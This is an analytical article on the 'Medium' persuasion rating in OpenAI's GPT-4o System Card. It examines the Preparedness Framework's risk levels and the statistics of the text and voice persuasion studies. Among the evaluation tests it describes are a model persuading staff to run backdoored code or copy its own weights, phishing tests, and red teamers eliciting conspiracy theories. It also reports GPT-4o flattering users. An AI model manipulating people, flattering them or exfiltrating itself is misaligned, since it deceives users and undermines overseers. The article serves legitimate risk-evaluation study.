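# GPT-4o's Medium Rating for Persuasion in OpenAI's August 2024 System Card

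## What was GPT-4o rated against, and what did "Medium" mean for persuasion?

OpenAI released its AI model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published a safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card*, on 8 August. It rated the model on four kinds of catastrophic risk. Three were rated Low (cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and the model acting on its own), and the fourth, persuasion, was rated "borderline medium". OpenAI used the highest of the four ratings as the model's overall rating, so GPT-4o counted as a Medium-risk model.

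The rating scale dates from December 2023. For persuasion, it consists of four short definitions, and the rating is only as informative as those definitions.

### The model and its system card

Before GPT-4o, voice conversations with ChatGPT used three models in sequence, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). One model turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a third model read it aloud. The middle model couldn't detect the speaker's tone of voice, laugh or sing, and replies with GPT-4 took 5.4 seconds on average. OpenAI trained GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") as a single neural network across text, images and audio. It takes in speech directly and answers aloud in about a third of a second, roughly the pace of human conversation. OpenAI therefore had to check the persuasiveness of both the model's writing and its voice, and it rated them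 separately.

A system card is OpenAI's public report on a model's safety testing and safeguards. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, OpenAI (2023) called these cards a key part of its approach to accountability. They were meant to explain what affects a system's behaviour, especially where this matters for responsible use. OpenAI took the idea from earlier research on "model cards", and by the time of the update it had published cards for GPT-4, GPT-4's vision features and two of its image generators.

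More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, probed GPT-4o for faults. Much of the system card concerns whether the new audio features might let the model imitate a user's voice, identify a stranger from a recording or reproduce copyrighted music. The persuasion result takes up little more than a page.

### The Preparedness Framework

The system card rated GPT-4o under a separate document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out in 27 pages how the company would track catastrophic risks from its most advanced models and what it would do about them. OpenAI had said in October 2023 that it was setting up a team called Preparedness to study these risks. In his statement to a US Senate forum on 6 December, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) wrote that the team wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk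 beyond hypothetical scenarios and towards measurement. OpenAI published the framework twelve days later and replaced it in April 2025 with a version that leaves persuasion to other policies.

Other developers were writing similar documents at the time, usually called "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits in advance to certain precautions once its models reach certain capabilities. OpenAI's version has much the same structure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *Scaling AI Safely*. OpenAI avoided the usual name, reasoning that a model's abilities can jump without a large increase in scale, for instance through a better algorithm.

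By catastrophic risk OpenAI meant any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people. Human extinction falls under the definition, but so do much smaller disasters. The company then picked four "tracked categories" to score:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, or CBRN
- persuasion, which also took in tests of deception and social engineering
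- model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself and to do AI research

OpenAI thought of the four as tripwires, the smallest set that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross.

AI persuasion was already a concern when OpenAI published the framework, though the category looks out of place beside the others because persuading people is legal and common. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently posted that he expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, as The Decoder recalled in its coverage of the framework. OpenAI also ran a public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse, and roughly 70% of the entrants stressed the help its models could give to malicious persuaders, writing about online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. OpenAI first called the category "individualized persuasion",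 which suggests messages fitted to a particular person. Mądry still used that name before the Senate forum on 6 December, but the framework published on 18 December uses only "persuasion", and none of its four definitions mentions tailoring.

Every category has the same four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), but their definitions differ by category. A model reaches Medium for CBRN, for example, if it gives existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat. That can't be measured on the same scale as Medium for persuasion, so a Medium rating in both doesn't mean the two are equally dangerous.

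A model gets two scores in each category, which OpenAI records in a table called the scorecard. For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI planned to test the worst version of the model it knew how to produce, without safeguards. This could involve carefully written prompts or extra training aimed at the misuse in question. Such efforts to bring out the most a model can do are called elicitation. For the post-mitigation score, OpenAI would run the same tests after adding its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

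Three rules depended on these scores. OpenAI could deploy a model, meaning release it for use outside the company, only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below. It could continue developing a model only if that score was High or below. If the pre-mitigation score was High or worse in any category, the company had to tighten security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and removing its safeguards. Low and Medium had the same consequences under all three rules, so the boundary between Medium and High was the one that mattered in practice.

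The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, proposes the ratings. The Preparedness team runs the tests and sends its evidence to the group, whose chair forwards a recommendation to the leadership. By default, the chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The group has no veto, and OpenAI stated that the leadership could decide without the group.

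OpenAI's first worked example of the procedure is about persuasion. In it, a newly trained model scores High before mitigation. The group's chair accepts the evidence, which blocks release and triggers extra security against theft, in this case probably by foreign disinformation groups. The teams add safeguards until the post-mitigation score falls to Medium, an outside auditor confirms the score if a qualified one can be found, and the model is released. The example doesn't describe what evidence would support a High score.

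### Four levels of persuasion

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion between people is rare because it takes effort, such as holding a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep or polishing a podcast. A model that can produce persuasive material of a given quality can produce any amount of it at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore defined a model's persuasive capability by the level of human persuasion that the model makes cheap and widely available. The risk at each level comes from an unlimited supply of material of that quality.

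| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere already and have little impact, so making them free changes next to nothing |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human writing or talk, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a one-to-one conversation with a randomly assigned person | A significant aid to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, and ordinary scams and targeted phishing |
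| High | Content that measurably matches the persuasive effect of a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
| Critical | Content strong enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A superhuman threat, usable for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

A Medium rating means that a model is roughly as persuasive as ordinary people, such as the average columnist or stranger. OpenAI compared the effect on politics, marketing and social engineering to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". With a Medium model, a campaign that can pay for ten competent writers gets the output of ten thousand, each about as convincing as before. None of the harms OpenAI lists under Medium is obviously a catastrophe by its definition. The company wanted the lower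 levels to help it "get in front of escalating threats", so a Medium rating is best read as an early warning.

The definitions are much less useful for determining exactly when a model crosses from one level to the next, because no persuasion level has a numerical threshold. The cybersecurity category at least gives an example figure, since a model reaches Medium there if it makes attackers more productive by some threshold, such as halving the time a key task takes. The persuasion definitions use only the word "comparable". It is unclear whether a model whose articles have four fifths of the effect of a newspaper's would count as comparable, or whether it would have to match the newspaper's effect. The definitions also don't specify the low-quality article that marks the bottom of the scale.

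The definition of Medium also includes two points of comparison, an op-ed and a conversation with a stranger, which may not be equally persuasive. A model that both writes and speaks, as GPT-4o does, could be as persuasive as a columnist in writing but less persuasive than a stranger in conversation, or the reverse. The definition does not specify which comparison should decide the rating in that case.

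The gap between Medium and High is wide. The best speechwriters and advertising agencies, gifted canvassers, successful preachers and most professional politicians are more persuasive than a typical op-ed, but they do not change the mind of a country. On a literal reading, a model as persuasive as any of them would still be rated Medium. A model could therefore become much more persuasive without reaching the rating that would block its release.

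It is also hard to see how one would show that a model had risen above Medium. Low and Medium compare the model's output with kinds of material, High compares it with a kind of person, a change agent, and Critical describes an effect on the audience. Researchers can test a comparison with material by showing some people the model's article and others a human's, then asking both groups what they think. The comparison with a change agent does not suit such an experiment, because people who move a whole country do so partly through reputation, organisation, timing and access to a large audience, and very little of that is in the text of what they write. OpenAI asked for an "empirically" comparable match, but did not name a change agent or describe a way of measuring one.

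Within weeks of the Preparedness Framework's release, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He liked much of it but marked the persuasion section "incomplete". He found "country-wide change agent" an odd term and took it to mean the people and groups who actually persuade others at scale. He wanted OpenAI to state how many people a model should be able to persuade, of what and under what conditions, and suggested numerical scores, such as 2.6. He rated GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, Low, "maybe a 1.5". He also doubted that a model able to write a typical op-ed would stay at that level in use, since it could tailor its argument to the reader, try again when it failed, and add voice or pictures. A test of generic text would miss all of this.

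OpenAI called its thresholds for Medium and above "speculative" and expected to refine them as research came in. It left the details of testing to the document's scorecard section.

### The tests OpenAI sketched

That part contains a mock scorecard, which OpenAI labelled as purely illustrative, with placeholders such as "X% vs Y%" in place of results. It is still the best evidence of what the company had in mind when it wrote the definitions, and it covers more than opinion surveys.

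Two of the tests concern political belief. In one, people read articles by the model or by human writers, and the testers compare how many come to agree with the article. In the other, people talk one to one over a long period with a digital "friend" who is either the model or a real person.

Other tests look at what people do. They measure whether the model's writing raises more money for a charity than human writing, whether it gets more people to install a browser extension, and whether it can produce a phishing email good enough to make employees enter their login details on a fake site. One test would send subtly dangerous research proposals to a biology laboratory and count the approvals. Two more would test whether an internal version of ChatGPT could get OpenAI's own staff to run code with a hidden backdoor, or to copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)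 to a new location. The last item is to monitor how many users turn to the models for political persuasion and whether any election campaign relies on them.

The imaginary model in this mock-up scores Medium before mitigation. It beats the human comparison on both tests of political belief, but it does no better than human material at raising donations or getting the extension installed, and it fails to trick the staff. So OpenAI pictured a Medium persuader as a model that changes what people think more than a person would but has no special power over what they do. Under the definition, a model only has to be comparable with people, so one that merely equalled human writers would be Medium by the definition but fall short of the example. A template full of placeholders is limited evidence, but the document leaves room for both a lenient and a strict reading of "Medium".

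The mock scorecard also shows safeguards bringing the model back down to Low, meaning it would be about as persuasive as a poor article. OpenAI did not explain how the safeguards would do this. Refusals make sense for weapons, where dangerous requests are usually ones that few honest users need answered. But people often ask for convincing essays for ordinary reasons, and an essay written for a school debate may be identical to one written for an influence campaign.

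Three terms are needed to understand OpenAI's persuasion tests of GPT-4o. The effect size is how far a message or conversation moved people's stated opinions, on average, in the direction it argued for. If support for a policy averages 50 points out of 100 among people who read nothing and 54 among people who read an article in its favour, the effect size is 4 points. The human baseline is the effect of comparable material from human writers or speakers, so choosing weak human material makes the model look more persuasive. A pre-registered threshold is a cut-off between risk levels that the testers fix before they know the results, so that they cannot adjust it to suit the score.

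OpenAI reported that it had used pre-registered thresholds for GPT-4o's persuasion rating, so at some point after December 2023 it must have turned "typical human-written content" into a testable cut-off. It did not give that cut-off when it described the persuasion tests.

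## Why did GPT-4o's text cross into Medium?

GPT-4o's Medium rating comes from its text, since OpenAI rated its voice Low. The evidence about the text comes from one experiment, which OpenAI described in three sentences and a bar chart. OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o articles and text chatbots changed participants' opinions on selected political topics, compared with articles by professional human writers.

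Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the professionals' articles, but it was more persuasive in "three instances out of twelve". OpenAI concluded from its pre-registered thresholds that GPT-4o's text "marginally" crossed from Low into Medium.

The higher rating is puzzling, because a model that beats human writers in three of twelve instances seems to lose to them most of the time. Whether the rating makes sense depends on what the twelve instances were, what counted as exceeding the human writers, and where the threshold for Medium was. OpenAI did not explain any of these in words, though its chart gives a good idea of what the instances were.

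### The twelve comparisons

The chart in the web version of the system card has four groups of bars: abortion, the minimum wage, immigration, and an aggregate of all topics. Each group has three bars for the liberal side and three for the conservative side.

The three bars for each side of each topic fit the experiment's human article, GPT-4o article and GPT-4o chatbot. Comparing each of the two AI formats with the human article, on both sides of three topics, makes twelve comparisons. Including the aggregate would make sixteen, but OpenAI reported it separately. This is an inference, but it is hard to get twelve from the chart in any other natural way. The labels "liberal" and "conservative" probably describe the position the material argued for, but the count is still twelve if they describe the participants' politics.

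One instance would therefore be something like comparing GPT-4o's article for a higher minimum wage with a professional's article for the same policy. OpenAI did not identify the three instances that GPT-4o won, and what the wins mean depends on which they were. Three wins on immigration might mean only that the human articles on that topic were weak, while three wins by chatbots might mean that conversations change people's minds better than articles do, whether they are talking to a human or an AI.

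The chatbots are a problem for the comparison in any case. A chatbot can respond to a reader's objections and an article can't, so when a chatbot beats an article, nobody can tell how much of the credit belongs to GPT-4o and how much to the format. A person typing the other half of the conversation might have done better still. The definition of Medium allows for a comparison with a human conversation partner, but the text study, as OpenAI described it, did not include one. (The later voice study did.)

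Comparing a chatbot with an op-ed is reasonable when the worry is cheap persuasion at scale. A political campaign can print the same op-ed a million times, but it can't hire a million people to chat with voters. If GPT-4o lets the campaign replace op-eds with conversations, the comparison measures what the campaign gains. It doesn't measure whether GPT-4o is as persuasive as a person, which is the standard OpenAI had used to define the levels.

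Comparing GPT-4o with professional writers suits the definition of Medium, which mentions op-eds. But the benchmark for Low is a low-quality article, and OpenAI did not mention including any in the experiment. The study could therefore show how close GPT-4o came to the professionals, but not how far it was above bad writing. Suppose GPT-4o's articles had 70% of the professionals' effect. GPT-4o would belong with the bad articles if those had 65% of that effect, but with the professionals if they had only 10%.

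### Matching people or beating them

The definition of Medium only requires a model to be as persuasive as typical human writing, but the model in OpenAI's mock scorecard is more persuasive than such writing by a significant margin on political beliefs. GPT-4o's result looks very different depending on which of these two standards OpenAI used as its threshold.

If matching people was enough, the rating should depend on how close GPT-4o came overall, and the number of individual wins hardly matters. "Not more persuasive" doesn't tell us how close it came, since the phrase covers both an exact tie and a model with half the effect of the human articles. A tie with professional writers would be a clear Medium, while half the effect would be hard to call comparable. The word "marginally" would fit a result in between, just above a cut-off at, say, 80% of the human effect. OpenAI gave percentages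 of this kind for GPT-4o's voice but not for its text. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #77: A Few Upgrades* (2024), interpreted the finding as showing that both text and voice were less effective than human persuasion. That may be true of the text, but OpenAI's wording establishes only that the text was not more effective.

If GPT-4o had to beat people, as the model in the mock scorecard does, it should have stayed at Low, because it did not beat them overall. It could reach Medium only if OpenAI also gave it credit for individual comparisons. "Marginally" would then be a good description, because the model failed overall but beat people in a few comparisons.

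Counting individual wins seems the more likely explanation, if only because OpenAI put the count next to its rating. Such a rule is reasonable because a propagandist doesn't need a model that is persuasive on every subject and can use it only for the topic, side and format where it works best. OpenAI had also promised to judge a model's risk before safeguards by the worst case it knew of, and an average over twelve cases doesn't show the worst one.

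Small experiments can produce lucky results. The more comparisons OpenAI makes, the more likely a mediocre model is to come out ahead in at least one by chance, and the biggest wins will tend to overstate the model's real advantage. OpenAI could check for this by rerunning the winning cases with new participants, but it did not report doing so.

### Is three out of twelve more than luck?

The answer depends on what "exceeded" means, and the two plausible meanings point in opposite directions.

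GPT-4o's three wins in twelve comparisons may mean only that its average effect was higher than the human one each time. If so, and if GPT-4o and the professionals were equally persuasive, each comparison would be like a fair coin toss, and GPT-4o should win about six. The chance of three or fewer wins would be about 7%, because they make up 299 of the 4,096 equally likely outcomes (1 with no wins, 12 with one, 66 with two and 220 with three). The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o was less persuasive than the professionals, and it falls short of the 5% standard that researchers commonly use.

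"Exceeded" may instead mean that GPT-4o's effect was higher by a statistically significant margin. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a model that is only as good as the professionals has a 5% chance of seeming better in any one comparison. Twelve comparisons would produce 0.6 such results on average, and the chance of three or more is about 2%. Many researchers would use a two-sided test, which lowers the chance of a false win to 2.5% per comparison. The expected number then falls to 0.3, and the chance of three or more to about 0.3%. Three significant wins would therefore be good evidence that GPT-4o outdid the professionals in some cases.

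If GPT-4o's text was more persuasive than the human-written text in some comparisons, it must have been less persuasive in others, or the overall result would have favoured it. For example, it could have won three comparisons by 3 points each and lost the other nine by 1 point each, for an average difference of zero.

The 7% and the 2% both depend on the twelve comparisons being independent, and they probably aren't. If this reading of the chart is correct, GPT-4o's article and its chatbot were compared with the same human article on each side of each topic. When the human article happened to do badly, both would tend to beat it.

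Correcting for this raises the 7% to about 11%. If the three pieces of material on one side of a topic are equally persuasive, and equally many people see each, the human article is equally likely to come first, second or third, so GPT-4o is equally likely to get zero, one or two wins. Six such sets of three give 729 equally likely outcomes, and 78 of them contain three GPT-4o wins or fewer. A similar correction raises the 2% to about 3%.

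| If "exceeded" means | Wins expected from a model equal to the professionals | Chance of a result like GPT-4o's, if comparisons are independent | Chance if each human article is used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher average effect | 6 | 7% (three or fewer) | 11% |
| A significantly higher effect (one-sided, 5% level) | 0.6 | 2% (three or more) | 3% |

So the three wins could be either a slightly disappointing score or a real achievement. OpenAI's wording slightly favours the plain meaning, on which GPT-4o lost most of its comparisons. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o did "marginally but not significantly worse" with varied human voices than with its standard ones. The company evidently distinguished significant differences from other differences when it wanted to, and it did not write "significantly" about the three wins.

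However, it would not be surprising if GPT-4o's text really was more persuasive than human writing on particular topics. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, a pre-registered experiment with 4,955 participants, found that the older GPT-4 rivalled human persuasion experts and surpassed them on some issues.

The rating could also be consistent with the plain meaning. A writer who is comparable to professionals should beat them some of the time, so OpenAI could sensibly have required a minimum number of wins as a sign of comparability. If it required three higher averages out of twelve, and the comparisons are again treated as independent, a model exactly as persuasive as the professionals would pass about 98% of the time. A much weaker model, with a one-in-ten chance of winning each comparison, would pass about 11% of the time. GPT-4o would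 have passed with no wins to spare. This rule would reconcile the definition, the count and the verdict, but there is no evidence that OpenAI used it.

### What OpenAI left out

The most important omission is the threshold itself. Fixing it in advance is a safeguard inside the company, but outsiders benefit much less because they have never seen it. They can't check that GPT-4o crossed the threshold or judge whether it was set at a sensible level. OpenAI's only indication of how close GPT-4o was to staying at Low is the word "marginally".

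OpenAI did not give a sample size for the text study either, although it gave one for the voice study. Without it, readers can't judge whether a small difference between groups was luck. Suppose that participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale and that their answers had a standard deviation of 30. If each person saw only one item, three topics, two sides and three kinds of material would make 18 groups, plus a control group. With 200 people in each group, or 3,600 before counting the control group, the difference between any two groups' averages would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way at the usual 95% level, so GPT-4o could beat a professional by 5 points through luck alone. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 2.6 points, and a 5-point lead would be hard to dismiss.

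OpenAI's written account of the text study gives no effect sizes or confidence intervals. Confidence intervals show the range of true effects that fit the data, so with them a reader could have seen whether the three wins were clear and whether the overall result was a near tie or a loss.

OpenAI also did not report how many human articles it used, how long people talked to the chatbots, or how it recorded their opinions. If it used one article for each side of each topic, the human baseline was only six articles, and one dull article on abortion could have produced two of GPT-4o's three wins.

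Academic researchers usually report such details for experiments of this type. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), for instance, reports a sample of 25,982 US adults recruited in April and May 2024. The chatbot study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives the minimum and maximum length of the conversations, the opinion scale and how the effect was calculated.

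It also remains unclear exactly how OpenAI elicited GPT-4o's persuasive abilities. OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind the articles and chatbots, or report whether it had trained a version of the model specially for persuasion. It wrote that it had tried various methods across its tests for catastrophic risk, "including custom training where relevant", but did not specify where custom training was relevant. For the biological tests, OpenAI described a research version of GPT-4o that it had trained to answer dangerous questions without refusing, but it described nothing similar for persuasion.

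Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) had earlier criticised OpenAI for not publishing these tests. In a forum post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, he welcomed their publication but found it unclear whether much more powerful prompting was possible for persuasion. A commenter on the post saw no mention of fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI does mention it for the biological tests, but not for the persuasion tests.

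Weak elicitation would lead the study to underestimate how persuasive GPT-4o can be. Chat models often add caveats and opposing arguments to political writing, which presumably makes it less persuasive, and a propagandist would try to remove them through prompting or training. If OpenAI used simple prompts on an ordinary version of GPT-4o, the study measured roughly what a casual user would get. A determined campaign might get more persuasive text, though how much more persuasive is uncertain. In the experiment with GPT-4, asking the model to write in the voice of a political party made no significant difference overall, but that is only one, fairly simple technique.

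## Why was GPT-4o's voice rated Low?

Red teamers, the outside testers who probed GPT-4o for faults, got it to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Earlier GPT models did the same in writing. The red teamers worried that such claims might persuade more people when spoken, especially if a user told the model to speak emotively or emphatically. OpenAI responded by citing its persuasion tests, in which GPT-4o's voice scored no higher than Low.

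Those tests only partly address the worry. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change people's party preferences, but did not report whether the spoken material contained anything false or whether it had told the model to speak with emotion. The effect of a calm case for voting Democrat or Republican is weak evidence of how persuasive an impassioned conspiracy theory would be. Still, OpenAI described the voice study much more fully than the text study and published effect sizes for it.

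### Clips, conversations and a week's wait

OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, meaning races that three election forecasters (the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball) all rated as likely, solid or safe for one party. OpenAI did not explain this restriction, but 2024 was an election year, and swaying a few participants was very unlikely to change the result in these states.

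Participants either listened to a recorded audio clip or had a live spoken conversation, and OpenAI compared GPT-4o with a human speaker in each format. It measured "hypothetical party preferences", presumably the party people would support in an imagined election. OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later and only then played them a debrief with audio clips for the opposing side, so the debrief can't explain any fading of the effects during that week.

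All the published versions of the system card describe this method in the same words, though OpenAI changed other details, such as the number of tasks in an outside laboratory's tests of autonomy (86 in OpenAI's PDF, 77 on the web page). The text gives the voice study's two ratios between AI and human effects, and the AI's results after a week. The other results are in the web version's chart.

| Format and time | GPT-4o | Human | GPT-4o's effect as a share of the human effect |
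|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, immediately | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% |
| Audio clip, immediately | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% |
| Conversation, one week later | 0.82% | 1.78% | 46% |
| Audio clip, one week later | -0.72% | 1.19% | No meaningful ratio |

OpenAI did not say what the percentages measure. They could be points on a 100-point scale or the share of people who switched party, but the ratios are the same either way.

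People were more persuasive than GPT-4o in both formats, but its voice still had an effect despite the Low rating. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point, while GPT-4o's voice moved stated preferences by about six points. The comparison is loose because a survey answer given right after a political pitch is much easier to shift than a vote.

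Conversation also seems to have helped the human speakers but not GPT-4o. The human effect was 1.03 points higher in conversation than in a clip, while GPT-4o's was 0.34 points lower. In text, however, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

One possible reason is that a spoken conversation can convey fewer facts than a written one of the same duration, because most people read faster than people talk. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations changed attitudes most in the conditions where participants reported learning most (a correlation of 0.87 across 15 conditions). But a difference of 0.34 points could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI did not report how long the conversations lasted.

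### Why the effects faded

After a week, GPT-4o's conversations retained 14% of their original effect and the human conversations 20%. The human clips retained 15%, and the AI clips retained none. The human speakers also lost at least four fifths of their effect, so the fading isn't specific to artificial voices. One short political pitch doesn't seem to change party preferences for long.

The effects of GPT-4o's written conversations about policy lasted longer than those of its voice. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. That experiment asked people in the UK about political issues, while OpenAI asked Americans about parties. Party loyalties are presumably older and firmer than opinions on a single policy, which would explain why people in OpenAI's study returned to their earlier views so quickly.

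A six-point effect that disappears within a week is nearly worthless to a campaign months before an election but could matter on the eve of one. Volunteers can't call every voter on the last weekend, but a cheap voice model might be able to, and it could also call voters every week. OpenAI tested only one exposure, so its figures don't show whether the effects of repeated calls would add up or the calls would just annoy people.

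The study also didn't test longer relationships with a voice, like the one with the digital "friend" in the mock scorecard. These are worth testing because, according to OpenAI's system card, some users in early testing spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." A single conversation with an unfamiliar voice can't show how much influence such a bond might give the model.

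It is also unclear whether OpenAI based the rating on the immediate effects or on those after a week. The framework's definition of Medium doesn't specify how long persuasion has to last.

### How much of this could be chance?

The figure of -0.72% for AI clips means that, a week later, listeners leaned very slightly away from the side the clip had argued for. OpenAI's written account does not give a margin of error, so it is unclear whether the clips backfired or the difference was due to chance.

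If OpenAI divided 3,800 people equally among five groups, a control group and one for each of the four kinds of material, each group would have 760 people. On the same assumptions as for the text study (a 100-point scale and a standard deviation of 30), the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The true effect of the AI clips after a week could be anywhere from -3.7 to 2.3 points.

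The margin of error would be smaller if OpenAI also asked for people's preferences beforehand and adjusted for the answers. In a later experiment with spoken AI conversations, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026, *The AI's Poker Face*) asked people the same question twice. Among people who had not talked to the AI, the first and second answers had a correlation of 0.94. If answers in OpenAI's study were that stable, its margin of error would fall to about 1 point, and the range for the AI clips would run from about -1.7 to 0.3. Losing the people who skipped the second survey would widen the range again.

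The range includes zero either way, so the negative figure is not good evidence of a backlash, but it does make it unlikely that the clips kept most of their original six points. If the margin was 3 points, the human figures after a week, 1.78 and 1.19, could also be partly or wholly due to chance.

The exact ratios also make the immediate results look more certain than they are. With the 3-point margin, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 35% to 99% for conversations and from about 44% to 121% for clips, so GPT-4o might even have been slightly better than the human speakers in clips. With the 1-point margin, people clearly beat GPT-4o in both formats. OpenAI could have resolved this uncertainty by publishing the group sizes and margins next to the ratios.

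### Voice against text

OpenAI did not compare GPT-4o's voice with its text in the same experiment, and it changed a great deal between the two studies. The Medium rating for text and the Low rating for voice therefore don't establish that GPT-4o writes more persuasively than it speaks, though OpenAI went some way towards that conclusion when it wrote that the voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks".

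| | Text study | Voice study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Opinions on selected political topics | Party preferences |
| GPT-4o's material | Articles and text chatbots | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Human baseline | Articles by professional writers | Audio clips and live conversations |
| Comparisons reported | Twelve, plus an overall result | Two |
| Participants | Not stated | More than 3,800 |
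| Follow-up | None reported | After one week |

The change of outcome could affect the result by itself. Many people know which party they prefer but have given little thought to the right level of the minimum wage, so they are probably easier to influence on the minimum wage. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* gives a more extreme example. Prompting the AI to provide information raised support for a petition far more than other prompts did, but about as many people signed the petition in either case. OpenAI's two outcomes are both stated preferences, so they are more alike than attitudes and actions are, and the problem may be milder here.

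The human baseline was also tougher for GPT-4o's spoken conversations than for its text chatbots, which OpenAI compared only with articles. If OpenAI had likewise compared the spoken conversations with the human clips, GPT-4o would have reached 73% of the human effect (5.74 divided by 7.82) instead of 65%. It would still have been less persuasive than the humans, so the tougher baseline doesn't explain the Low rating on its own.

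The number of comparisons may matter more, if GPT-4o's text was rated Medium because it won three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI reported only two comparisons for the voice, and both were averages. They would hide it if the voice was unusually good at arguing for one party or with one type of listener.

The voice study improved on the text study by comparing each format with its human equivalent and checking whether the effects lasted. If OpenAI had repeated the text study with the new method, text might have scored Low too, and voice might have reached Medium under the old method.

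### Is 65% of a stranger "comparable"?

One of the framework's examples for Medium is a conversation with a randomly assigned person, and the voice study seems to have tested this directly by including human conversations. GPT-4o's voice had 65% of the effect of those conversations and OpenAI rated it Low, so the company evidently did not consider 65% comparable to the human effect.

The clips suggest where the threshold for Medium might lie. If OpenAI used the ratio of immediate effects, the threshold was above 78%, and under the same rule GPT-4o's writing would have had more than 78% of the professionals' effect. If OpenAI instead required the model to beat people in at least some comparisons, the voice fell well short.

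All of this assumes that the human speakers were ordinary people. OpenAI described them only as "another human" and didn't say whether they were other participants, hired speakers or trained canvassers. If they were canvassers, 65% of their effect might match a random stranger's, and the voice would deserve a Medium. Low is easier to defend if they were other participants with no practice at persuading people.

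Low, defined as the level of a poor article, doesn't describe GPT-4o's voice well. As with the text, OpenAI reported no comparison with low-quality material, so the study can't show that the voice was that weak. The voice had two thirds to four fifths of the human effect, which seems to place it between the definitions of Low and Medium, and OpenAI had to choose one.

### Later experiments with AI voices

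A proper comparison of voice and text would randomly assign people to hear or read the same AI arguing for the same position. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing the two as "sparse", and their experiment had no text group. The experiment is still a useful test of whether GPT-4o can change minds by talking.

The researchers recruited 616 people in the UK and asked whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. In one group, the researchers told the model to hold the position that feminism had not gone far enough, and in another, that it had gone too far. They gave it no position in a third group, and they never told it to persuade anyone in any of the three.

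Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when GPT-4o took that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the other. When it had no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". On a 100-point scale, these shifts would be 9.6, 3.8 and 3.7 points, roughly the range of OpenAI's immediate results. A single average can hide large differences between positions like this one. The researchers did not test whether the shifts lasted or compare GPT-4o with human persuaders.

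The experiment also used a different system from the one OpenAI rated. GPT-4o wrote only the text of the replies, and other models handled the speech, as in ChatGPT's voice conversations before GPT-4o. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's arguments still persuade people who hear them, but it is weak evidence about what the built-in voice adds.

One of its findings is relevant to the red teamers' worry about delivery. Frantzi and colleagues used another AI model to check the transcripts for flattery and avoidance of disagreement, and found them in at least 87% of conversations in every group. People rated these conversations 1.7 points more persuasive on a 10-point scale, but their opinions changed no more than those of people in other conversations. An agreeable manner may therefore make an AI seem more persuasive without making it better at changing opinions. This was only a correlation, and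 the analysis used transcripts rather than audio, so an emotional tone of voice could still have a different effect.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison because it includes both text and audio. AI persuaders were more persuasive than control conversations in both, but the audio group had only 24 people and the standard text group 32. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only a large difference between text and audio, about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The audio participants could also read a transcript as they talked, so the comparison doesn't fully separate hearing from reading.

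Research on human messages suggests the difference in persuasiveness between speech and text may be modest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that frontier models beat expert persuaders in writing, but cautioned that spoken conversation differs from text in many ways. It also cited large studies that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and no benefit from adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations.

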